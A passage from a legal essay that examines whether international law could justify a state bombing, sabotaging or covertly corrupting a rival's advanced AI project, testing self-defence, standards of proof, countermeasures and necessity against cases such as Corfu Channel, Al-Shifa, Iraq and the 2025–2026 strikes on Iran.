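| A private laboratory loses control | Nobody, unless the system counts as an attacker | Possibly when the escaped system is attacking A and B cannot or will not stop it |

B can stop a private laboratory much more easily than A can, because B's police can enter the building and cut the power. A would therefore have to share its evidence and ask B to act before A could call force necessary. If B refused, it might be neglecting a duty to prevent harm to other states, but it would not have attacked A.

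### What the Court left open in 1996

The best legal authority for the claim that a state may use force against whatever threatens its survival is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court held that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully do so in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened its existence. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it.

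The Court's doubt was about which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, and A does not have that entitlement yet. The doubt therefore does not support the argument A's lawyers could make, that if survival might excuse nuclear weapons, it must excuse a few conventional missiles. The judges referred to every state's "fundamental right" to survival, but in the same sentence they tied it to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". They also held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51.

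The judges disagreed about what their indecision meant, and the United Nations' official summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), sets out their separate views. Judge Bedjaoui insisted that the Court had not opened the way to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. Judge Guillaume argued that states remain free to act where the law has no rule, so a state may use nuclear weapons if it has no other way to survive. His opinion is the most useful one for A, but he too accepted that states may use such weapons only in self-defence under Article 51. Judge Fleischhauer would have allowed a state that had been attacked to use them as a last resort, but only if it met every ordinary condition of self-defence, including proportionality.

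Vice-President Schwebel accused the Court of setting aside the UN Charter just when the supreme interests of states were involved. A's reading would deserve that criticism even more, because under it the Charter would stop limiting force whenever a government believed its existence was at risk.

State practice since then doesn't help A either. After the United States announced its doctrine of preemption in 2002, most states confirmed that self-defence is lawful only against attacks that are under way or imminent, according to the legal scholar Christian Tams.

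### Self-preservation and "illegal but legitimate" force

The war against Iran revived the argument from survival. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, published by Just Security in early March 2026, the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen accepted that the American and Israeli attack was hard to justify as self-defence, and asked why so many Western governments had been forgiving. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had said that classifying the war under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister had said the operation did not comply with the law but had to be weighed against "the principle of reality".

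Shany and Cohen thought that friendship with the United States and hostility to Iran partly explained this. They suggested that two older ideas might also be coming back.

One possible legal basis for force is the right of self-preservation. Many nineteenth-century lawyers, drawing on earlier writers such as Emer de Vattel, held that a state's first duty was to survive and that this duty could override its other obligations. Governments used the idea to defend preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. The usual view is that the *Caroline* standard limited this right and the UN Charter replaced it. Shany and Cohen wrote that one could argue the right had never quite disappeared, and pointed to the Court's 1996 passage, American practice after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the word "inherent" in Article 51.

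The other idea is that force can be "illegal but legitimate", meaning that it breaks the law but is morally justified. It originated in 1999, when NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia without Security Council authorisation to stop atrocities and ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Supporters ask other states to tolerate a breach in an exceptional case, rather than claiming that the law allowed the bombing.

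Shany and Cohen did not endorse a right of self-preservation, calling its return "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it. But they had some sympathy for Israel's position because Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, the Security Council had failed to act, and the law required Israel to wait until a potentially fatal attack was imminent or had begun. They warned that if international lawyers offered no workable answer to such threats, powerful states would increasingly ignore the law.

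Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton rejected both ideas outright in their reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 9 March 2026). They wrote that governments sometimes change customary law by breaking it, but that a government doing so has to propose a new rule for everybody. The United States and Israel had proposed none, and had not sought support from the Security Council or the General Assembly. Dannenbaum and Hamilton thought the two countries could not have found nine votes in the Council even without a veto.

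They also argued that a right of self-preservation would go beyond even the last-window test and make war an ordinary tool of policy again. Such a right would benefit, at most, the few states that can fight far from home. Countries whose existence really is in danger, such as Ukraine, depend on other states to defend the present limits on force. Threatened states also have alternatives to war, including sanctions and non-forcible cyber measures.

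They consider Kosovo a poor precedent for the attack on Iran. Even defenders of the Kosovo intervention had in mind a campaign narrowly designed to stop atrocities. Very few states, most prominently Britain, claim a right to use force for that purpose without approval from the Security Council or a regional organisation.

Dannenbaum and Hamilton have the better legal argument, because mild reactions to the war cannot establish a right that neither attacker clearly claimed. Shany and Cohen are more convincing when they say that the UN often fails states in danger, and their critics largely agree, though they blame the veto. Dannenbaum and Hamilton would reform the Security Council or make more use of Uniting for Peace, a procedure that lets the General Assembly recommend action when a veto blocks the Council. Neither remedy would do much to help a government that expected a catastrophe within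 months.

Even so, Shany and Cohen's reasoning would give A little support. They stressed that they knew of no other modern case in which one state had called so openly and for so long for another's destruction, whereas B has threatened nobody. A's claim to legitimacy is also weaker than NATO's in 1999, because NATO was an alliance responding to atrocities and A would be acting alone on the basis of a forecast.

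A could improve its chances of being forgiven by halting its own projects, publishing its evidence and winning the support of many other states, including some friendly to B. Governments that shared its fear of extinction might then tolerate an illegal strike, but they would have much less reason to do so if A only feared falling behind B.

### Turning the rule on American and Chinese laboratories

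Dannenbaum and Hamilton doubt that the countries attacking Iran, or those that supported them, would accept a right of self-preservation if others could use it against them. The AI argument should be tested the same way. The United States and China lead in AI, so they would be the obvious targets. If a state may strike whatever threatens its survival, Russia could lawfully bomb a data centre in Texas. Delaney points out that the logic of sabotage applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because it cannot otherwise compete.

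Russia's lawyers could describe the danger by quoting public statements from American executives. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

The rule also fails when two states are close to superintelligence at the same time. The United States and China could each claim a right to bomb the other's laboratories. Neither could then lawfully shoot down the other's missiles, since both attacks would count as lawful self-defence. The law on force is supposed to distinguish an attacker from a victim, and this rule would not do so.

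Supporters of MAIM can partly answer this. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other, so they may be content for every state to have the same right, which is at least consistent. But TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by MAIM's proponents, told American readers that the United States must make clear that any rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". An American president seeking to turn that policy into law would have to accept that China could lawfully destroy an American data centre for the same reason.

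### Whether the precautionary principle could justify force

A might look for support outside the law on force. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

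The precautionary principle seems to address the greatest difficulty with the argument for force, which is that nobody can prove what a superintelligence would do, but the principle's legal status is disputed, especially outside environmental law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule. Lawyers also disagree about its content. The strong version requires states to act against uncertain dangers, while under the weak version uncertainty merely doesn't prevent them from acting.

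Some supporters would go further and make the developer prove that its technology is safe. A would welcome that, since B's company probably could not do so. But in *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay about factories on a shared river, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the idea does not yet have enough international support.

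The strong version would require B to regulate the company on its territory, A to regulate its own companies, and the two states to cooperate. Even this version would not lead to a missile strike. When Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant in 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to share information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them. Druzin and his co-authors discuss regulation and cooperation, not force. They also accept that precaution does not release states from their trade and investment obligations, so it is hard to see how it could release them from the ban on force.

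The two bodies of law also treat doubt in opposite ways. Precaution allows a government to act before the evidence is conclusive, because a needless safety rule usually wastes only money and time. Self-defence puts the burden of proof on the state that uses force, because a mistaken attack kills people and may start a war. A strike on a nuclear-armed rival could itself cause irreversible harm, so a cautious government would have as much reason to fear the strike as the AI project.

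A could still cite the principle when asking B for information and inspections, or when defending its own limits on trade in dangerous AI products. If B refused to regulate the company at all, A could argue that B was breaching a duty to protect human life. That claim would be novel, and even if a court accepted it, the breach would not be an armed attack.

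## What evidence an attacking state would need

Even if state A could rely on the last-window test, it would still have to show that B's project met the conditions. Most of what A knew would come from secret intelligence, and governments have bombed and invaded other countries on intelligence that proved wrong.

### Burden and standard of proof

In international courts, a party that relies on a fact has to prove it. A state claiming self-defence must therefore prove that an armed attack occurred or, if the law lets it act earlier, that one was imminent. In Mekay's *Airstrikes on Iran* (2025), D'Alessandra applied this to the 2025 attacks on Iran, saying that the burden falls on the state using force.

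How strong the proof must be is much less settled. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four standards that international courts have used:

- prima facie evidence, which merely points towards the claim
- a preponderance of evidence, which makes the claim more likely than not
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes it substantially more likely than not
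- proof beyond reasonable doubt, which makes it virtually indisputable

The International Court of Justice has never said which of these standards of proof applies to self-defence. Its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area, but insisted that the evidence leave "no room for reasonable doubt". A would also want to rely on circumstantial evidence, since it can't enter B's data centre to collect proof. But A would be inferring a future attack that might never come, rather than explaining past explosions as Britain was.

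In the Nicaragua case, the Court asked for "convincing evidence" and rejected some of the American material as insufficient, without explaining what would have sufficed. The Court was stricter in *Oil Platforms* than many lawyers expected. The United States showed that mines moored near the one that damaged its warship carried Iranian serial numbers, and the Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) criticises the Court for not identifying the standard it was applying.

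Green infers from the two cases that the Court was in effect requiring clear and convincing evidence, and argues that it should say so. He thinks a bare probability is too little, because a state claiming self-defence is the first judge of its own case, but that it is unrealistic to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt from a government under attack. His reading of the cases is open to challenge. In *Armed Activities*, the Court required "weighty and convincing" evidence for some alleged attacks and apparently accepted less for others. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats "convincing" as another wording for one of the three traditional standards.

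Green's proposal is still the most sensible one, but he designed it for attacks that have already happened, and A would have to meet it with a forecast. B would also have trouble justifying force in response to the malware, because it would need to prove that A wrote it. Code that resembles A's earlier work would probably be treated like the mine serial numbers in *Oil Platforms*, which the International Court of Justice found suggestive but not conclusive.

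### What states tell the Security Council

A state's report to the Security Council under Article 51 does not have to include evidence. The Lieber Institute's *The UN Soleimani Report and the U.S. Article 51 Notification* notes that neither the Charter nor the Council gives further guidance on what a report should cover. The UN expert who investigated the killing of Soleimani recommended that states submit evidence of an ongoing or imminent attack and explain why their response is proportionate. *The Reporting Requeriment to the Security Council* proposes a lower minimum that includes an explicit reference to Article 51 and information on how the state meets the conditions for self-defence.

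The letters states send to the United Nations about their use of force vary a lot. When several countries fought Islamic State in Syria, the United States sent a detailed legal explanation, while Britain and France gave far less detail, according to the Better World Campaign. Just Security pointed out that Israel's letter of 17 June 2025 on its attack on Iran did not expressly invoke self-defence or mention Article 51. In the letter the United Nations circulated about the 2026 war, the American ambassador cited no intelligence or inspectors' findings. He argued that any judgement of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct".

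Other governments often don't reply to such letters. According to a United Nations summary (2021), most participants at a meeting on Article 51 thought this silence should not count as acceptance. Van den Herik (2017), in *“Proceduralising” Article 51*, suggested that the Security Council set up bodies, ideally expert panels, to evaluate claims of self-defence. Without such bodies, A could meet its reporting duty in the missile case by submitting a page of accusations.

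In the malware case, A would not report to the Security Council, since it denies involvement. The missing report would count against A if its role became known and it then pleaded self-defence. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that the absence of a report may indicate whether a state itself believed it was acting in self-defence.

### Honest mistakes

An attacking state could gather strong evidence and still be wrong. On a strict reading of Article 51, the right of self-defence exists only if there is an attack, so a strike made by mistake is unlawful however careful the state was. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 uses a more lenient test, based on whether the state's judgement was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

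Governments have mostly faced this problem after shooting down airliners. In July 1988, an American warship in the Persian Gulf mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Germany, seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic cautiously accepts a defence of honest and reasonable mistake, but only for reactions made with no time to deliberate. *The Downing of Flight PS752*, a post in RMLNLU Law Review about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, argues for strict liability, under which the state is responsible even if its mistake was reasonable.

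Milanovic's version would not help A, because A has about a year to decide, while the captain of a warship may have minutes. A may also be mistaken about the law rather than the facts. If A knows that B has no plan to attack but believes that building superintelligence is itself an armed attack, better intelligence about B would not correct the error, and a defence of factual mistake would not cover it.

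Criminal lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake makes self-defence justified or only excuses it. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends the first view for domestic law. Applying that view between states would be awkward, because if state A's reasonable mistake made its missile strike on state B lawful self-defence, B might have no right to shoot at the launchers. If the mistake were only an excuse, A might escape some of the blame, but the strike would remain wrongful and B could defend itself.

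### Al-Shifa and Iraq

On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. It told the Security Council that the factory produced chemical weapons and that Osama bin Laden's organisation used it. Green lists the strike among those for which the United States claimed to have compelling or convincing evidence.

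The 1998 US strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan is now a standard example of force based on evidence that nobody outside one government could check. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that American officials said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They never released the sample for independent testing. The factory made medicines, and a chemist working for its owner found no trace of EMPTA at the site. In 1999 the US government unfroze the owner's assets when he challenged the freeze in court. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and none were sent.

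An AI data centre raises the same difficulty as a factory that could make either medicine or poison, because the same chips can train a commercial model or a military one. The data centre is harder to investigate from outside, because a training run leaves nothing beyond the building that an attacking state could sample, whereas a chemical may leave traces in the soil.

The political case for invading Iraq in 2003, and much of the legal case, depended on claims about weapons that a whole country was supposedly hiding. The United States argued that Iraq had breached the Security Council resolution that set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. It did not invoke preventive self-defence, as Just Security notes. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council in February 2003 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was still trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles,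 and the head of the IAEA reported in March that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

After the invasion, an American-led search found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies erred partly because analysts treated Iraq's evasiveness as a sign of guilt. A's analysts could easily make the same error about B's company, which would hide its research from competitors even if the research had no military use.

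### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel told the Security Council that Iran had developed trigger mechanisms, detonation systems and warhead plans. Four days later, according to Völkerrechtsblog, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a nuclear weapon. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had also said that year that Iran was not building one. Israel kept most of its own intelligence secret. Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, thought Israel's claim could not stand without "substantially more compelling evidence".

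The gap between the president's claims and the intelligence was wider in 2026. President Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked. Time (2026) contrasted this with Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate two weeks later, which said that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard 2026) omits that sentence and says instead that Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage and was refusing inspectors access to key sites. The next day, ABC News (2026) reported, she repeated that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. Under international law, a president's opinion does not establish that a threat is imminent, though her answer may describe how the American government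 makes decisions.

The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) found that satellite images showed some cleanup at bombed sites but no sign that Iran had restarted sensitive nuclear work. Grossi said his inspectors saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons".

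*No Evidence Iran Is Building a Nuclear Bomb* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that Grossi also called Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium and its refusal of full access serious concerns, and said he could not give assurance that the programme was peaceful. These doubts were a good reason to press for inspections, but they did not meet the attackers' burden of proof, and the first round of bombing had made them worse. By September 2025, according to *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025), inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium because they had lost access to the main sites after the strikes.

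Without proof that Iran would attack, the American government reversed the burden of proof. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations argued that, given Iran's record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous to assume" that Iran would not use a nuclear weapon. This reasoning required Iran to prove that it would never attack, which no state can do.

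### What A would have to prove about B's project

A would need to establish five facts about B's project, and the evidence gets weaker as the list goes on.

| Fact | What A could probably show | What A probably could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Satellite images of the site, its power use and the company's chip purchases | Which model the company is training there, or how much of the site is serving ordinary customers |
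| Its capability | Tests of released models, and perhaps stolen results for unreleased ones | That success in a test means the model could, for example, disable A's nuclear forces |
| How soon it will be dangerous | How fast earlier models improved | When the next one will become dangerous, or whether it will |
| Intent | Speeches, military contracts and intercepted plans | A decision to attack that B's leaders have not made |
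| A strike would work | That missiles can destroy the building | That no copy of the model exists elsewhere, or how long the delay would last |

A could not learn much about the company's capabilities by testing its public models, because the company may have stronger ones it has not released. To find out, A would need a source inside the company, and publishing the source's information might expose the source.

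The attacking state would also have to choose a measure of capability. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is one candidate, but a good score would not prove that the model could disable the state's nuclear forces. The state could run more direct tests, such as simulated cyberattacks, only if it had obtained the model.

Governments' public statements about rivals' AI are far too general to supply the missing evidence. In her March 2026 statement, Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in artificial intelligence, but identified no project, date or plan of attack.

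No inspectorate exists to verify an attacking state's claims about a foreign AI program, and MIRI's draft treaty, which refers to "credible evidence", is not in force. The attacking state could invite the target state to admit outside experts and cite any refusal as evidence, but the company running the program would have ordinary commercial reasons to keep them out. The attacking state could also show its evidence privately to friendly governments, which might win their support, but everyone else would still have to trust its account.

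Even the effect of a strike is hard to predict. President Trump claimed that the June 2025 attack had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, but early American intelligence assessments cited by Xu suggested that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. While bombs can at least bury uranium, a strike on an AI company would leave intact any copies of its model kept elsewhere.

### A 30% chance of attack

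Suppose A's analysts assess four claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. They are 99% sure that the project exists, 80% sure that it will produce a model able to disable A's nuclear forces, 75% sure that it will do so within the year, and 50% sure that B will then attack at once. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 30% chance that all four claims are true.

Courts do not attach numbers to standards of proof, but rough ones help to show how A would fare.

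| Standard | Rough threshold | Is 30% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Some supporting evidence | Perhaps |
| Preponderance | More than 50% | No |
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | No |

Three of the four facts are more likely than not, so A might ask a court to judge each one separately, but it would still fail on intent. If a new intercept raised the estimate for intent to 60%, A could prove every fact by a preponderance of the evidence and still be bombing a country that probably wasn't going to attack, because the chance of all four facts being true together would be only about 36%.

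A's defence minister may calculate differently. If B's attack would kill 10 million people and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it, then with a 30% chance that B attacks, the strike saves 1.5 million lives on average (30% × 50% × 10 million). If the strike also has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 20 million, it causes one million deaths on average. The minister concludes that striking would save a net half a million lives on average.

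On these figures, striking is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 20%. If the attack would kill a billion people, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. When the feared catastrophe is large enough, this reasoning can justify a strike on almost no evidence, which is why it appeals to people who fear superintelligence. In law, a larger feared harm does not lower the standard of proof. Judge Higgins even thought that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence, though Green would keep one standard for every alleged armed attack.

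A can't show convincingly that B will attack, but it might show convincingly that there is a 30% risk, and its lawyers could argue that this is enough. Whether that argument helps depends on the meaning of imminence. Bethlehem's principles include the probability of an attack as one factor among several, so a serious risk might carry some weight. Schmitt requires that the attacker has committed to attacking, and Roscini requires that the attack is unavoidable, so a 30% risk would not meet either test, however well A documents it.

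If A's estimate is right, a government that obeys the stricter tests will suffer a terrible attack in three such cases out of ten. Under the minister's rule, though, seven strikes in ten would hit a country that was not going to attack, and B could apply the same arithmetic to A's missiles. Governments would also supply their own numbers, which nobody outside the government could check. An official who halves the probability can get the same answer by doubling the estimated death toll.

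## Countermeasures, necessity and retorsion as justifications for covert sabotage

In the corruption case, state A's intelligence service secretly spoils a training run in state B. A has probably not used force, so it doesn't need a right of self-defence. But if the operation violated B's sovereignty or was a prohibited intervention, A still needs an excuse. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contain only six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. B has not consented, no outside force made A act, and distress covers only officials saving their own lives or those of people in their care. A could call the operation a countermeasure against an earlier wrong by B, or plead necessity because of the danger of B's project. It could also drop the operation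 and choose retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act by which an injured state presses a wrongdoer to stop or make amends. If B unlawfully held A's ships, for instance, A might withhold money that it owed B under a treaty, and pay once B let the ships go. Articles 22 and 49 to 54 set the main conditions:

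- B must have committed a wrongful act that injured A.
- A must aim to make B stop the wrong or repair the harm, and not to punish B.
- A must first call on B to comply, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
- The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake.
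- A must choose measures that it can reverse, as far as possible, and end them once B complies.
- A may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights.

The last condition excludes the missile case, the killing of the engineer and very probably the malware case. Only the corruption case could qualify.

State A takes countermeasures at its own risk. If State B did nothing wrong, the International Law Commission considers A responsible for its own breach, even if A honestly believed it was the victim. Canada says in the CCDCOE collection that a state needs reasonable grounds for blaming another but does not have to present the evidence a court would require. This standard makes countermeasures easier to start, but it doesn't excuse a state that accuses the wrong government.

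Tribunals have allowed some latitude on proportionality. A 1978 arbitration arose after France stopped an American airline from switching to an aircraft of a different size in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was somewhat harsher economically, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the dispute affected American aviation policy in general.

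The International Court of Justice was stricter in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia later diverted most of the river through its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

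A's response must be proportionate to the injury B has caused, not to the catastrophe A fears. If B had stolen six months' worth of A's research, A might defend an operation that delayed B by about six months, but it could not defend one meant to end B's AI programme permanently.

### Whether training or stealing a model is a prior wrong

B breaks no rule by training an advanced model, so the training alone does not entitle A to take countermeasures. A might argue instead that B is failing in a duty to prevent serious harm to other states. But under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so A would have to wait for the disaster. B could breach a narrower duty earlier, such as a duty to share information about the risks, but A would have to show that such a duty applied. Even then, A would be responding only to B's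 failure to share information, and ruining months of work would be a very severe response to that.

Theft of model weights makes a better case for countermeasures. Suppose B's intelligence service broke into A's leading laboratory and copied them. If A can prove who did it, the act is clearly B's own. It was unlawful on the strict French and African view of sovereignty, but probably not on views that require damage, because A's copy still works. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised each other not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but that promise was political, not a treaty.

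To treat the theft as a wrong, a government with large intelligence services would therefore have to endorse a rule that makes much of its own spying unlawful.

If A accepted that consequence, it could demand that B delete the weights and pay compensation. If B refused, A could interrupt a training run that used the weights, keep an undamaged copy of the company's work, and offer to restore it once B complied. This would be a plausible countermeasure, because B would know what it had to do and could get its training run back. In the corruption case, A makes no demand, and the months of work are lost whatever B does.

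### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, without access to the other model's weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests, many of them sent through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the customers were. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the alleged campaigns go back to late 2024.

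To justify countermeasures, the United States would have to show that the distillation broke international law and that China was responsible for it, and it would have trouble showing either.

The agencies accuse the companies of violating American companies' terms of use, but those terms are private contracts, and breaking one does not in itself breach an obligation between states. American lawyers could quote China's own statement that "unauthorized penetration" of foreign networks may be wrongful. But even if the distillers lied about who they were, they mostly put questions to a service built to answer them, and the service kept working. The United States could also claim that China had failed to protect American trade secrets, as World Trade Organization rules require. It would then have to use the WTO's dispute procedure, which secret sabotage would not satisfy because members need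 authorisation before they retaliate.

Attributing the companies' conduct to China is harder still. It would count as China's only if China had instructed the companies, or had directed or controlled the specific operation. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that heavy American funding of the contras and general influence over them were not enough to make everything they did an American act. Even a state-owned company is legally separate from the state, unless the state uses its ownership or control to obtain a particular result. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of instruction, direction or control. An intercepted instruction from Beijing to distil a particular American model would support attribution.

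Awareness could matter under a separate rule from *Corfu Channel*, where the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But the acts would still have to violate the rights of the United States, not just its companies' contracts, so the argument fails for the same reason as before.

On the published allegations, then, distillation would not entitle the United States to corrupt a Chinese training run. But *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies have proposed something that may have a similar effect. They want American companies to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them, so that a Chinese model trained on those replies would learn less. The United States would hardly need a legal justification for this, because the companies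 would be changing their own product on their own servers without entering anyone else's system. The agencies are also recommending the measure, not instructing companies to adopt it, so the attribution rule that protects China here would protect the United States too. The United States would have a weaker legal position if it ordered companies to plant a hidden fault that later caused physical damage in China.

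### Whether a countermeasure can be secret

Article 52 requires a warning, which can defeat a cyber operation because the target will look for the weakness and repair it. Several governments therefore reject a strict duty to give notice. CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures* quotes a British statement that notice is the one area where Britain departs from the Commission's rules on countermeasures. Britain adds that the secrecy must be necessary and proportionate. The UK government has since applied the exception both to responses to covert intrusions and to countermeasures that depend on covert capabilities. Israel's statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national positions, agrees that there is no absolute duty. Austria, quoted by the CCDCOE, keeps the duty but accepts that it may not apply in urgent cases.

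The exception has gained acceptance, at least among states with strong cyber forces, but it would not justify A's sabotage. A countermeasure still has to get the wrong stopped or repaired. A secret operation can do that directly, for instance by disabling a server from which B's hackers are copying A's files. In the corruption case, B's company thinks its own engineers made a mistake, so B has no reason to change its behaviour towards A. If the company had been training on stolen weights, A could argue that it had at least stopped B from profiting from them. That is probably the best argument for calling covert corruption a countermeasure, though B would still have the weights and could start again.

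Brazil distrusts countermeasures more generally. In a statement reproduced by the CCDCOE, it warns that they invite abuse because states are so unequal, and that states differ in their ability to trace a cyber operation or check another government's accusations. A state could easily invent a hack by another state if nobody else could examine the evidence.

If B discovered the sabotage, it would have a stronger claim to countermeasures than A. B could demand that A stop and pay compensation, and if A refused, B could interrupt one of A's training runs. A could not lawfully reply with countermeasures, because B's action would be a lawful response to A's own wrong.

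### Help from other states

Governments disagree about whether a state that has suffered no injury may take countermeasures on behalf of another. The Commission left the question open in Article 54 after finding only a few examples. In 1998, for instance, several European governments banned Yugoslav flights because of the violence in Kosovo. Britain decided not to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required.

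In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue distinguishes two kinds of countermeasure that governments often confuse. A third-party countermeasure responds to a breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide, and needs no request from a victim. A collective countermeasure is taken at the request of the injured state, whatever rule the wrongdoer broke. Estonia's president argued for collective countermeasures in cyberspace in 2019. By February 2025, eleven states had taken a position on countermeasures by uninjured states, and six of them clearly supported some form.

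Supporters of collective countermeasures say the present rule is unfair to states without skilled hackers, and that if allies may help with self-defence, they should be able to help with lesser responses. Michael Schmitt once thought collective countermeasures impermissible, but he explains in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) that new threats and talks with policymakers changed his view. The Danish government says practice has not fully settled the matter.

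Suppose B stole weights from a company in D, a small ally of A, and D asked A to interrupt B's training. On Estonia's view, A could do whatever D could lawfully have done itself. Austria's statement would not help A, because it covers breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole, and stealing one company's model is not such a breach. A request from D would not fix the legal defects in the corruption case either, because A would still be acting without a demand and doing irreversible damage.

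### The plea of necessity

A state pleading necessity admits that it broke a rule and argues that it had no other way to escape a grave danger. It does not have to show that anyone wronged it, which makes necessity more promising than countermeasures for A, particularly if A fears an accident rather than an attack. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal called the Commission's version of the plea controversial, but in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the International Court of Justice accepted the plea as part of customary law.

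In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground near Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil towards the coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the International Law Commission discusses the episode as an example of necessity. The danger was visible, the ship was already a wreck, and other remedies had failed.

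Under Article 25, A would have to meet all of the following conditions, and it would not be the sole judge of whether it had.

State A must be protecting an essential interest. Preventing the deaths of its population would certainly count, and preventing human extinction would protect an essential interest of the whole world. It is much more doubtful that keeping State A's rank as a great power would count.

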